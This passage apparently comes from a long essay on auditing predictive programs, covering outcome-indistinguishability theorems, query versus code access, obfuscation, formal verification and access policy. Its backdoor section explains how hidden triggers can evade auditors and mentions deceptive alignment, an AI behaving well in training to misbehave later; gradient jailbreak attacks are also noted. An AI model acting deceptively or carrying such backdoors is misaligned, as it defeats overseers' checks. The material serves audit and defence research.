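- Anyone who has the right answers to most problems on a rung can quickly work out the right answer to any problem on that rung.

Each rung has its own test, which rejects every file from the other rungs. On the bottom rung, the test computes f₁(x) itself, which is easy, and accepts if the result matches the outcome in the file. On the next rung, computing f₂(x) from scratch would take too much computation, so the test queries the program for answers on rung 1, combines them into f₂(x), and compares that with the outcome. Every higher test works the same way, using the program's answers on the rung below. A test near the top therefore needs about as little computation as one near the bottom, because it computes only the step up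 from the rung below and the program does the rest.

A higher test can rely on answers from the program under audit because the test one level below has already checked them. If those answers were bad, the program has already failed that lower test, and the results of the higher tests no longer matter.

The harder difficulty is that a program can pass a test and still give some wrong answers. Dwork and colleagues set the limit at ε = 1/(100m) and track the errors from rung to rung. On rung 1 the real outcome always equals f₁(x), so the test accepts 1/m of all real files. If the program passes, the test must accept at least 0.99/m of the simulated ones, so at most 1% of the simulated outcomes on this rung are wrong. A prediction that rounds to the wrong answer, 0 or 1, is off by at least 0.5, so it produces a wrong simulated outcome at least half the time. At most 2% of the predictions on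 rung 1 can therefore round to the wrong answer.

Even a 2% error rate could ruin the test on rung 2. If the test made 1,000 queries, about twenty answers would be wrong, and the errors might fall on exactly the problems it needs. The test therefore uses the third property to convert each problem into several randomly chosen ones on the same rung, queries those, and combines the answers. For every problem, including those the program gets wrong, this gives the correct answer with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of any error in the whole calculation to 1%.

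The test on rung 2 now accepts a correct outcome with probability at least 0.99 and a wrong one with probability at most 0.01. It accepts at least 0.99/m of the real files. If the program passes, the test also accepts at least 0.98/m of the simulated files, so fewer than 3% of the simulated outcomes on rung 2 are wrong and fewer than 6% of the predictions round to the wrong answer.

Up to 6% of the program's answers on rung 2 may be wrong, but the test corrects these errors before using the answers to check rung 3, so the error rate on rung 3 is also at most 6%. The same step works for every rung up to m, so a program that passes every test is right, after rounding, on at least 94% of the problems at the top. One more round of error correction turns the program into a method for solving all of them. A program that passes must therefore do nearly as much computing as the hardest problem on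 the ladder requires.

### Counting cliques

Dwork and colleagues make this concrete with graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. A *clique* is a group of points that are all linked to one another, such as two linked points, a triangle, or four points with all six links. The problem on rung j is to count the cliques of size j in a graph with n points.

The step from one size to the next goes through each point's neighbours. Take a point, and count the cliques of size j − 1 among the points linked to it. Each of them forms a clique of size j when the point itself joins. Doing this for every point counts each clique of size j exactly j times, once for each of its members:

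j × (cliques of size j) = sum, over all points, of the cliques of size j − 1 among the point's neighbours

In a complete graph on four points, where every pair has a link, each point has three neighbours with three links among them. The sum is 4 × 3 = 12, and dividing by 3 gives the four triangles. Removing one link leaves two points with two links among their neighbours and two points with one, so the sum is 6 and the graph has two triangles.

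In the simplest case, an auditor can check a triangle count on four points with four queries. In a graph with n points, the check takes n queries and about n³ computing steps, whatever the size of the clique, plus some extra queries for error correction.

Checking that the program's answers agree with one another is not enough by itself, because a program that reports zero cliques of every size satisfies the equation with zero on both sides. The ladder detects such a program because its bottom test counts the cliques directly and every higher test compares the sum with the outcome in the file.

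Outcomes in the theory are yes or no, but a count is a number, so each file also contains a random string of bits that selects some of the count's binary digits. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. For example, 4 is 100 in binary, so if the string selects the first two digits, the outcome is 1. To recover a digit, the test queries the program once with that digit selected and once without it, and checks whether the answer changes.

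The error correction, which comes from earlier work by Goldreich and Rothblum, works for counts even if just under a quarter of the answers are wrong. The conversion lowers that limit to just under a sixteenth, or 6.25%, which is barely enough for the 6% in the argument.

### The clique theorem

The resulting theorem assumes that, for some constant α > 0, no randomised algorithm can count cliques of size k in a graph of n points in fewer than about n^(αk) steps. Under this assumption, for each k there is a population and a set of k tests, each running in about n³ steps, for which any predictor that satisfies query-access OI with ε = 1/(100k) needs at least n^(αk) steps, up to a factor logarithmic in n.

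For comparison, suppose n = 1,000 and k = 12. *Faster Combinatorial k-Clique Algorithms* (Abboud, Fischer and Shechter, 2024) gives the running time of the fastest known algorithm for detecting k-cliques as n^(ωk/3), where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Because ω is at least 2, that is at least n⁸, or 10²⁴ steps. The tests take around 10⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Dwork and colleagues conclude that if this algorithm is the best possible, passing the audit takes about as much computing as calculating Nature's own probabilities.

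When the tests are the same size but use only records, a program of about n³k² gates can pass them, ignoring constants. If αk is well above 3, that program is too small to pass the query tests, provided the clique assumption holds for circuit size as well as running time. Sample access and query access are then separated, because an auditor who can query the program can find fault with it, while one with the same computing power but only the archived records cannot.

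The limit of 1/(100k) is less demanding than it looks. Only one file in k comes from any given rung, so the limit corresponds to a mismatch of one percentage point within a rung. Still, the theorem gives no useful bound at the limits used in most of the examples so far. At ε = 0.01 the ladder has a single rung, and counting cliques of size 1 means counting points. The theorem's lower bound on running time also doesn't match the upper bound. In terms of ε, the lower bound is n^(α/(100ε)), so its exponent grows with 1/ε, while the exponent in the upper bound grows with 1/ε². The running time actually needed could lie anywhere in between.

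A more serious reservation about using these tests to audit decisions about people is that they require knowing how the outcomes are related. The tests work because their designer knows that the outcomes are clique counts and how the count for one graph follows from the counts for others. A medical board has no formula that derives one patient's survival from the survival of a thousand related patients. The theorem proves that populations exist in which queries make this much difference, but it doesn't establish whether any real population is like that.

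### A theorem from a milder assumption

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on cliques. *BPP* is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. *PSPACE*, which contains BPP, is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. If the two classes differ, a problem constructed by Trevisan and Vadhan provides a suitable ladder, whose number of rungs, m(n), grows polynomially with the problem size n. Then, for some population, no polynomial-time predictor satisfies query-access OI with ε = 1/(100m(n)), even though every test runs in polynomial time.

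The paper's formal corollary gives the limit as 1/m(n), while the general theorem behind it uses 1/(100m(n)). Omitting the factor of 100 appears to be a slip. Each test in this construction accepts files from only one rung, so its advantage cannot exceed 1/m(n), and every program would pass at that limit.

The result under the milder assumption is weaker than the clique version in three ways. Computing Nature's outcomes may take exponential time, whereas in the clique version a computer can produce them in polynomial time for a fixed k. The limit shrinks as the problems get larger, while in the clique version it depends only on k. Finally, the result shows only that no polynomial-time program passes, without the specific running time that the clique theorem gives.

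### The assumptions after October 2026

Nobody has proved that counting cliques is hard. To make the assumption plausible, Dwork and colleagues cited results that tie it to better-known conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of those conjectures and partly refuted another.

The more important one is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a logical formula with three variables in each clause. According to ETH, this takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. An algorithm that detected cliques of size k in n^(o(k)) steps, with an exponent that grows more slowly than k, would have refuted ETH. Counting cliques that fast would have refuted #ETH, the corresponding hypothesis about counting the solutions of a formula. Researchers who believed ETH therefore had good reason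 to believe that detecting and counting cliques were hard.

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm that OpenAI released. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, which is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. It also counts the solutions, so it refutes #ETH as well as ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes both hypotheses with an algorithm that uses no randomness. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports a later proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that is easier to follow, self-contained and 18 pages long.

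The other conjecture concerns k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. It implies that detecting cliques of size k takes about n^(k/2) steps, with k/2 rounded up. For k = 3, the conjecture was that no algorithm improves on n² by a polynomial factor. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams 2026, with Josh Alman) gives an algorithm that takes n^1.9992 steps. It also refutes a hypothesis about cliques whose link weights add up to zero. Its abstract does not list ordinary cliques, or k-SUM for larger k, among the problems it settles.

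None of this makes counting cliques easy, because the old results turned a fast algorithm for cliques into a fast algorithm for 3SAT, not the reverse. Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum explain in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem* that if the size of the clique may grow with the graph, a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for cliques exists exactly when ETH is false, so one must now exist. But the ladder uses cliques of a fixed size k, and for those they prove only the direction from cliques to 3SAT. For a fixed k, an algorithm with OpenAI's running time would also be much slower on large graphs than checking every set of k points, which takes about n^k steps. More generally, Computational Complexity notes that the consequences researchers drew from ETH may still be true.

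Nobody appears to have published an n^(o(k)) algorithm for counting cliques by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because barely six weeks had passed since the refutations, and ETH had lasted 27 years before them. Before the refutations, according to Abboud and colleagues, fast matrix multiplication was the only technique that improved on n^k by a polynomial factor.

The separation could hold even if clique algorithms improved considerably. An improvement like the one for 3SUM, where the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, would only make α slightly smaller. Even if the exponent grew like √k instead of k, passing the query tests would still take more time than any fixed polynomial once k was large enough, whereas passing the record tests would not. The construction would become useless only if someone found a single power of n that is enough for cliques of every size,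 apart from a factor that depends only on k.

There is still a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists. Detecting cliques is *complete* for a class of problems known as W[1], so a fast algorithm for cliques would give fast algorithms for the whole class. The same is true of counting cliques and the counting version of the class. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by Bill Gasarch on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Fortnow, includes his unpublished note from two years earlier on why people believed such conjectures. One reason was that many people had tried and failed to find fast algorithms, which Gasarch called "not mathematical evidence" in the note. For P ≠ NP, he put more weight on completeness, and he regretted that nothing comparable supported the conjecture about 3SUM. Completeness does support the conjecture that cliques have no fast algorithm, although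 W[1] is a much narrower class than NP.

Replacing ETH with something weaker would not automatically restore the rest. Computational Complexity suggests the hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Chen and colleagues' proof turns a fast clique algorithm into a 3SAT algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, and such algorithms now exist. To contradict the weaker hypothesis, the proof would have to produce, for every c between 0 and 1, however small, a 3SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^c) steps.

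The obvious substitutes for cliques are no more secure. Dwork and colleagues mention that algebraic versions of k-SUM and of the orthogonal vectors problem would also suit their construction. But part of the k-SUM conjecture has been disproved, along with the stronger form of ETH behind the usual argument that orthogonal vectors is hard. Dwork and colleagues name the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, as another promising candidate.

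The October results do not affect the assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. Refuting it would require polynomial-time randomised algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, including 3SAT and the rest of NP. OpenAI's algorithm takes far longer than polynomial time even for 3SAT, and Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. So even if counting cliques were easy, there would still be populations for which no polynomial-time program could pass an audit with queries. But the theorem would then guarantee this only for outcomes that may take exponential time to compute, and for limits that shrink as the problems grow.

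## Theory: what reading the code adds, and where it stops helping

An auditor with the code can run the program on any input, as under query access, and can also study how it works. Write ⟨p⟩ for the full description of the program p as a string of bits. *Code-access OI* holds if every test A in the class obeys

|Pr[A(i, o*, ⟨p⟩) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, ⟨p⟩) = 1]| ≤ ε

Code-access OI, like the conditions for the lower levels, concerns only how well the predictions match outcomes. Suppose the board searches the code for a special rule that gives one named patient a survival chance of zero, and accepts every file if it finds no such rule. Because this test ignores the outcome in the file, it accepts real and simulated files equally often, and its advantage is zero whatever the code contains. A program can therefore satisfy code-access OI and still have the special rule. Whether an auditor can find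 such rules is a separate question, answered mostly by cryptography and the study of software.

### How much of the program the auditor can process

At the lower levels, Dwork and colleagues could fix the size of the tests in advance. A fixed size makes little sense with code access, because a test of 1,000 gates cannot read the description of a program with a million gates, let alone run it. So they let the tests grow with the length L of the description, and worked out how large a passing program may have to be for different growth rates. Describing a program with S gates takes about S log S bits, so a description of length L corresponds to roughly L/log L gates.

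If the auditor's effort grows more slowly than the program, reading the code adds little to having the records. Suppose each test has at most s + (L/log L)^δ gates, where δ is less than 1. Then some program of size O(s × ε^(−2/(1−δ))) passes every test. With δ = 0, the bound is s/ε², the same as for the record audit. With δ = ½, it is s/ε⁴, which is larger but still manageable. For a program of a trillion gates, an auditor with δ = ½ gets only about a million gates beyond the basic allowance s, enough to read only a small fraction of the description.

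An auditor who has enough computation to run the program q times for each file is in about the same position as one with query access. Given an input and the description of a program with S gates, a general-purpose circuit can compute the program's answer using S × (log S)^c gates, for some constant c. A test with s + q × S × (log S)^c gates can therefore answer q queries of its own. (The theorem as printed omits the factor q, but its proof includes it.) The bound on the size of a passing program is the query-access bound, s × q^(O(1/ε²)), multiplied by (1/ε)^(O(1/ε²)) and a similar power of log(sq). The extra factors come from encoding and decoding the program in every round of the audit-and-update algorithm.

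With (s + L)^k gates for some fixed k, an auditor can do more than run the program. It could, for instance, compare every gate with every other. The algorithm still stops after O(1/ε²) updates, but each update now builds in a test that may be as large as the k-th power of the description's length. Dwork and colleagues bound the growth by

S(t+1) ≤ (3 × S(t))^(2k)

Each update multiplies the exponent by 2k, so the final size is s^(2^(O(1/ε²))). If k = 2 and the program has 1,000 gates after the first update, the bound is 8 × 10¹³ gates after the second and 3 × 10⁵⁷ after the third.

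The lower bound for query access also applies to code access, because a program that passes every code test also passes the tests that merely run it. But Dwork and colleagues prove no lower bound specific to code. The sizes q^(O(1/ε²)) and s^(2^(O(1/ε²))) are both upper bounds, and the true requirements could be much closer together. They therefore prove, under assumptions about hard computations, that queries allow stronger tests than records, but they don't prove that code allows stronger tests than queries.

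### Tests much larger than the program

For any one program, the description ⟨p⟩ is the same string in every file the board examines, so we can build it into the test, just as we can build in a lunchtime auditor's summary. This gives a no-access test of the same size, which takes only the patient and the outcome as input. Therefore, if the class contains every test up to a given size, a program must meet the same requirements to pass whether or not the tests have access to its code. These requirements are demanding because the tests may be larger than the program. An actual auditor still needs the code to know which of these tests to run.

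Earlier work had given several arguments that a program must be larger than the tests it must pass. But in *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) show that for any Nature, there is a size s and a program of at most that size that no test with up to s^100 gates can catch with an advantage above 1/10. The earlier arguments fixed the size before choosing Nature, whereas here the size may depend on Nature, within a range set in advance.

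The idea resembles the audit-and-update algorithm. The process starts with a small program and, whenever a test with s^100 gates catches it, adds the test to the program, which makes the program bigger. The limit on the number of updates still applies, so the program must eventually reach a size at which no test with s^100 gates catches it.

For files of n bits, Dwork and Tankala's example allows sizes of up to n^(10^300) gates, so the theorem does not describe a program that anyone could build. But it shows that an auditor with far more computing power than the program may still fail to notice that the program is wrong. Even if nature is too complicated for any program of polynomial size to approximate, a program of that size will pass the audit.

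### What any working copy gives away

For claims about the program itself, cryptographers have proved that reading the code can reveal more than queries can. Software vendors wanted to distribute working programs without giving away how they work. An *obfuscator* is meant to do this by rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but is unintelligible. Ideally, an efficient reader of the rewritten code would learn nothing they could not have learned by running it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

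"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" constructs a family of programs whose source code cannot be hidden by rewriting. Anyone who holds code that behaves the same as a program in the family, however scrambled that code is, can quickly recover the original source code. An auditor who can only query a randomly chosen program from the family cannot guess even one particular bit of its source code noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

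The construction relies on the fact that code can be an input to other code. In a simplified version, a program has two parts. The first gives a secret reply to a secret password and ignores everything else. The second accepts any short program as input and releases the hidden bit if that program gives the right reply to the password. An auditor with the code can feed the first part to the second and get the bit without knowing the password. An auditor who can only query the program would have to write a suitable input program, which means guessing both the password and the reply. The full proof is more complicated, mainly because a circuit cannot take an input as long as its own description.

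Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and no hospital would buy software like this. But they show that the result does not depend on complicated programs. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, it also holds for fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates, which are closely related to neural networks with a fixed number of layers. The result also holds for obfuscators that are allowed to make occasional mistakes.

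This shows that an auditor who can only query a program cannot always learn as much as one who can read its code. It does not provide the separation missing from the OI hierarchy, because the hidden bit is a fact about the program and is unrelated to how well predictions match outcomes.

### Different programs with the same behaviour

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires only that if two programs of the same size give the same answer to every input, no efficient reader can tell their obfuscated versions apart. With unlimited time, an obfuscator could list all circuits of that size in a fixed order and output the first one that behaves like the original, so both programs would become the same circuit. In 2010 Barak and colleagues saw only very slight hope for an efficient method. In 2020 Jain, Lin and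 Sahai constructed one whose security rested on assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

Such a method would limit what a medical board could certify from code. Suppose that two survival programs make identical predictions for every possible file, but only one estimates the patient's ethnicity along the way. If the developer obfuscates its program before handing it over, the board cannot tell which of the two it was. Even the complete code may therefore not be enough to certify a claim about how a program reaches its answers, such as the claim that it never estimates ethnicity. The definition guarantees nothing about two programs that differ on even one input.

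A developer would have to obfuscate a program deliberately, and the board could then demand the unobfuscated version. But code can be hard to read even when nobody tried to obscure it. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and a neural network's weights come without comments or variable names. Current interpretability tools can describe some of a network's activity in words, but those descriptions don't prove how the network behaves.

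### Failures too rare for queries

The benefit of reading code is clearest when a developer claims that something never happens. Suppose the developer promises that its program never gives anyone a survival chance of exactly zero. The board draws 10,000 files at random from the patients on whom hospitals will use the program, runs them all, and finds no zeros. If the true rate of such failures is f, the chance of finding no zeros is (1 − f)^10,000, which drops to 5% when f is about 0.0003. The board can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3 in 10,000, but a rate that high would still produce about 300 failures in a million uses.

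N clean queries give an upper bound of about 3/N on the rate. The board therefore needs about 3 million clean queries to certify a rate below one in a million, and about 3 billion for one in a billion. If the software makes decisions quickly and with little compute, even 3 billion queries may be feasible.

The calculation assumes that the queries come from the same population as the uses, so it does not cover someone who picks inputs deliberately. Suppose each file has 128 yes-or-no entries and the program fails on just one of the 2^128 possible files (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). An auditor who made a billion queries a second for a century would have roughly one chance in 10²⁰ of finding that file. Choosing the queries cleverly does not help if the program's other answers contain no clue to which file it is. The failure will almost certainly never affect an ordinary patient by chance, but someone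 who knows the file and can submit it could trigger it.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) describes more generally what an auditor can learn about a program that answers yes or no from a fixed number of uniformly random inputs and the program's answers to them. The properties an efficient auditor can test this way are essentially those that depend only on the program's average answers within a limited number of easily recognised groups of inputs. A failure on one file in 2^128 has no visible effect on any such average.

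An auditor who has the code may be able to settle the matter without trying any inputs. If the program adds up weighted attributes, the auditor can find the lowest possible score in 128 steps by setting each attribute to whichever value gives the lower sum. If the program is a decision tree with 10,000 endpoints, every possible file ends at one of them, so the auditor can cover all 2^128 files by checking only the endpoints.

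Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for circuits in general. Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1 is the *circuit satisfiability* problem, and a fast method for every case would prove that P = NP. The new 3SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not help much here, because the usual way to turn a circuit into a 3SAT formula introduces a variable for every gate. A circuit with 128 inputs and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed running time of OpenAI's algorithm on a formula of that size is far longer than the time needed to try all 2^128 inputs.

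If circuit satisfiability turned out to be easy, an auditor could learn more from code than from queries. Barak and colleagues point out that an auditor with the code could then quickly tell a circuit that outputs 1 on a single, randomly chosen input from one that never outputs 1, which an auditor with only queries cannot do. If one-way functions exist, the family of unprotectable programs they construct shows that code reveals more than queries. They leave open the case in between, where satisfiability is hard but one-way functions do not exist.

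### Proofs about every input

An auditor who cannot answer a question about all inputs may still be able to check someone else's answer. In *formal verification*, a person or an AI system writes an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, along with a proof that the code meets it. A much simpler program then checks the proof step by step. The developer can supply the proof, and the auditor does not have to trust the developer or repeat the search for it. A correct proof removes the margin of error that sampling always leaves, but only for the property it covers.

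People have traditionally written such proofs for only a few critical systems because they take so much work. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a proof that its program, run as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or runs with several threads, and it does not show that the program computes the right answer.

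*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists what users of a verified program still have to trust, such as the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment. For a medical program, the specification is the hardest part. The board could state exactly that a more advanced tumour must never raise the predicted chance of survival, and a proof of this would cover every possible patient, including those with combinations of attributes that no archive contains. But no proof about the code alone can establish that the predictions for patients over seventy are right on average, because that depends on what happens to the patients. To check accuracy, an auditor with the code therefore needs data on outcomes as much as any other auditor does.

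Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks much smaller than those behind chatbots. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. A typical property was that a certain score stays below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They also showed that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete in general, so the effort can grow very quickly with network size.

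In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Transformers are the type of network used in language models. Running a network on every possible input already proves its accuracy, but that proof is very long, so they looked for shorter ones based on how the networks work. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network.

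Proving accuracy was possible here because the right answer has an exact definition. Most requests to a chatbot have no such answer. Size is also an obstacle, since the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. But even with unlimited computing power, an auditor who wanted to prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice would first have to define dangerous advice mathematically.

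### Backdoors

The rare failure in the example may be deliberate. A *backdoor* is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a program to pick out suspicious returns. The program is right about 90% of returns, but its maker has arranged for it to clear anyone on a secret list. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient auditor can detect some backdoors, even by reading the program's weights.

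That result is about auditors who have to judge a program before anyone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender already has a particular input and only needs to decide whether it is the trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and a function f from some class.
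2. Chance picks the trigger from that population.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger and may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of the population.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability ½, and has to say which.

The defender has the complete code and can draw random inputs along with the program's answers. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it freely could swap the roles of the original and altered functions, and the defender could then only guess.

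How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the *VC dimension* d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender's smallest achievable chance of error is d × ε, up to a constant factor. To achieve it, the defender uses a random sample of the program's answers to predict its answer to the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the program's actual answer, the defender raises the alarm.

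Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. A sample of 30,000 inputs has about a 3% chance of including an altered one. If it includes none, the prediction is wrong at most about 3% of the time. If the backdoor affected one input in a thousand, any sample large enough to learn from would probably include altered inputs. This method doesn't use the code, so an auditor with queries and unlimited computing power could use it just as well.

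Reading the code becomes useful when computing power is limited. The vote requires learning the function, and efficient learning methods exist only for some classes of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that every class with an efficient learning method also has an efficient defence. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence, even though the defender has both the code and the suspicious input.

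Defence is easier than learning for small decision trees, at least if all possible files are equally likely. Consider a tree with 1,000 endpoints, and call an endpoint rare if fewer than one file in 100,000 reaches it. The rare endpoints together receive less than 1% of files, so the original tree almost certainly sends a randomly chosen trigger to a common one. If the altered tree also sent the trigger to a common endpoint, at least one file in 10¹⁰ would reach both endpoints, because each endpoint only fixes the answers to certain questions. The attacker would have changed the answer for all of those files. This is impossible if the attacker may change the answers for only one file in 10¹², so the altered tree must send the trigger to a rare endpoint.

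The defender therefore only has to follow the suspicious file through the tree and count the questions. In this example, an endpoint is rare if a file reaches it after 17 or more questions. Counting them takes no longer than running the tree once, but it requires the code, because someone with query access sees only the final answer.

Christiano and colleagues did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the motive was to learn about deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system deliberately behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. ARC cautions that the theorems are informative about this only to the extent that the analogy holds. Nobody has shown that the situations in which such a system might misbehave would resemble a randomly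 chosen trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead remove backdoors without looking for them. They explain the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, they pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating the procedure with new values of u and taking the most common result makes errors very unlikely, even though nobody has identified the inputs that give wrong answers.

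Their methods for predictors also answer one question by asking the program several random ones. Asking about files similar to the suspicious one would not be enough, because an attacker could have altered the program's answers on all of them. The methods need only queries and, in some cases, correctly labelled examples, and they assume nothing about the program that the auditor cannot verify. The corrected prediction has good accuracy on average and is nearly the same whether or not the program had a backdoor, but it may still be wrong for the patient in question.

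In return, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that the true outcomes nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial, or a function of only a few attributes. They prove that no method can work without some assumption about the population. The error correction in the clique ladder uses the same technique, which works there because the clique counts of different graphs are related in a known way.

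A medical board would first need evidence that survival nearly follows such a rule. It could look for this in its records, but if a simple formula fitted them well, the board could use that formula as its own predictor. Goldwasser and colleagues anticipate this objection and require that correcting a program take less work than learning a new one from scratch. The method would therefore be worthwhile only if the board knew what kind of rule survival follows but found that learning the rule itself took too much work.

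## The policy arguments tested against the theorems

Researchers debating auditors' access mostly agree that auditors should at least be able to query the system. They disagree about what else an audit needs and how much of it a company can safely share.

### What the two sides ask for

Casper and colleagues hold that queries alone are not enough. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who learns the guesses can correct those answers without removing the underlying flaw. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot turns down a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

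White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which show which small changes to an input push the output towards a failure and so make the search for failures much faster. Gradient searches on openly available models produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading closed models of 2023. Auditors can also alter a model's activations directly, look for particular concepts inside the network, or fine-tune it to see whether a capability that safety training suppressed comes back. Outside-the-box access helps them trace a fault to its source. For instance, researchers who searched widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

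Cen and Alur first ask which single kind of access reveals the most about the system people will use. They compare the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. The first three don't determine the system's behaviour, because the same data or procedure can produce very different models. Only the trained model's answers are firm evidence about that model. An auditor can also reuse the same queries after the developer changes the architecture, use them to test situations that have not yet arisen, and repeat them at little cost.

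Cen and Alur make black-box access the minimum but say it is not always enough, since it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the training procedure might have questioned the weighting much earlier. Still, Cen and Alur think access to the entire learning pipeline is often unnecessary.

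The two papers therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest, and mainly about the default level of access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access for any audit meant to provide a high level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would start with queries and add only the access a particular requirement calls for.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) agree with Casper and colleagues on access to general-purpose AI (GPAI) and mostly discuss how to provide it safely. They compare black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe.

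Proposals from 2026 divide access into stages. Charnock and colleagues define three levels, matched to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant jump in capability, and white-box access would be for step changes or when the release decision depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest requires a few weeks to a few months of black-box access and some internal information, and they loosely estimate its cost at $300,000 to $600,000. White-box access starts at the third level, which involves several years of continuous oversight. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier AI and the second, with grey-box access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

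### Theft, secrets and staff time

While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. If "code" means the complete program, the claim is wrong in principle, because an auditor who has the program can also query it. If "code" means source code without the weights, the claim has some merit, because that code does not determine how a neural network behaves.

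The more serious objections concern security. Charnock and colleagues list several:

- Someone could steal the weights, or reconstruct parts of the model from its activations and gradients.
- Evaluators could leak methods for getting around the safeguards, or misuse a version of the model that has none.
- Evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another.
- Setting up and supervising the access takes up the time of staff who may have neither the time nor the experience for it.

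The law also protects secrets. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the EU's data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate. But Tlaie and Farrell cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets auditors of very large platforms access source code and all relevant data.

Queries carry some of the same risk, since a competitor with enough answers can train an imitation of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes queries that reveal as much as possible about the property under audit and as little as possible about the model. The auditor chooses them from a prepared pool, so the model's owner can control what the queries expose. This protects the owner but somewhat limits the audit. If the pool doesn't include a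 version of the patient in the file with one fact changed, the auditor can't ask the kind of follow-up question that makes query access stronger than records.

Other industries already let outsiders see valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues mention the "clean teams" that examine a company's confidential data before a merger and take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also say that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than outside auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Tlaie and Farrell agree that on-site work is the most secure arrangement, but they think requiring it generally is unfeasible for now because AI has no comparable international authority and governments would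 fear espionage.

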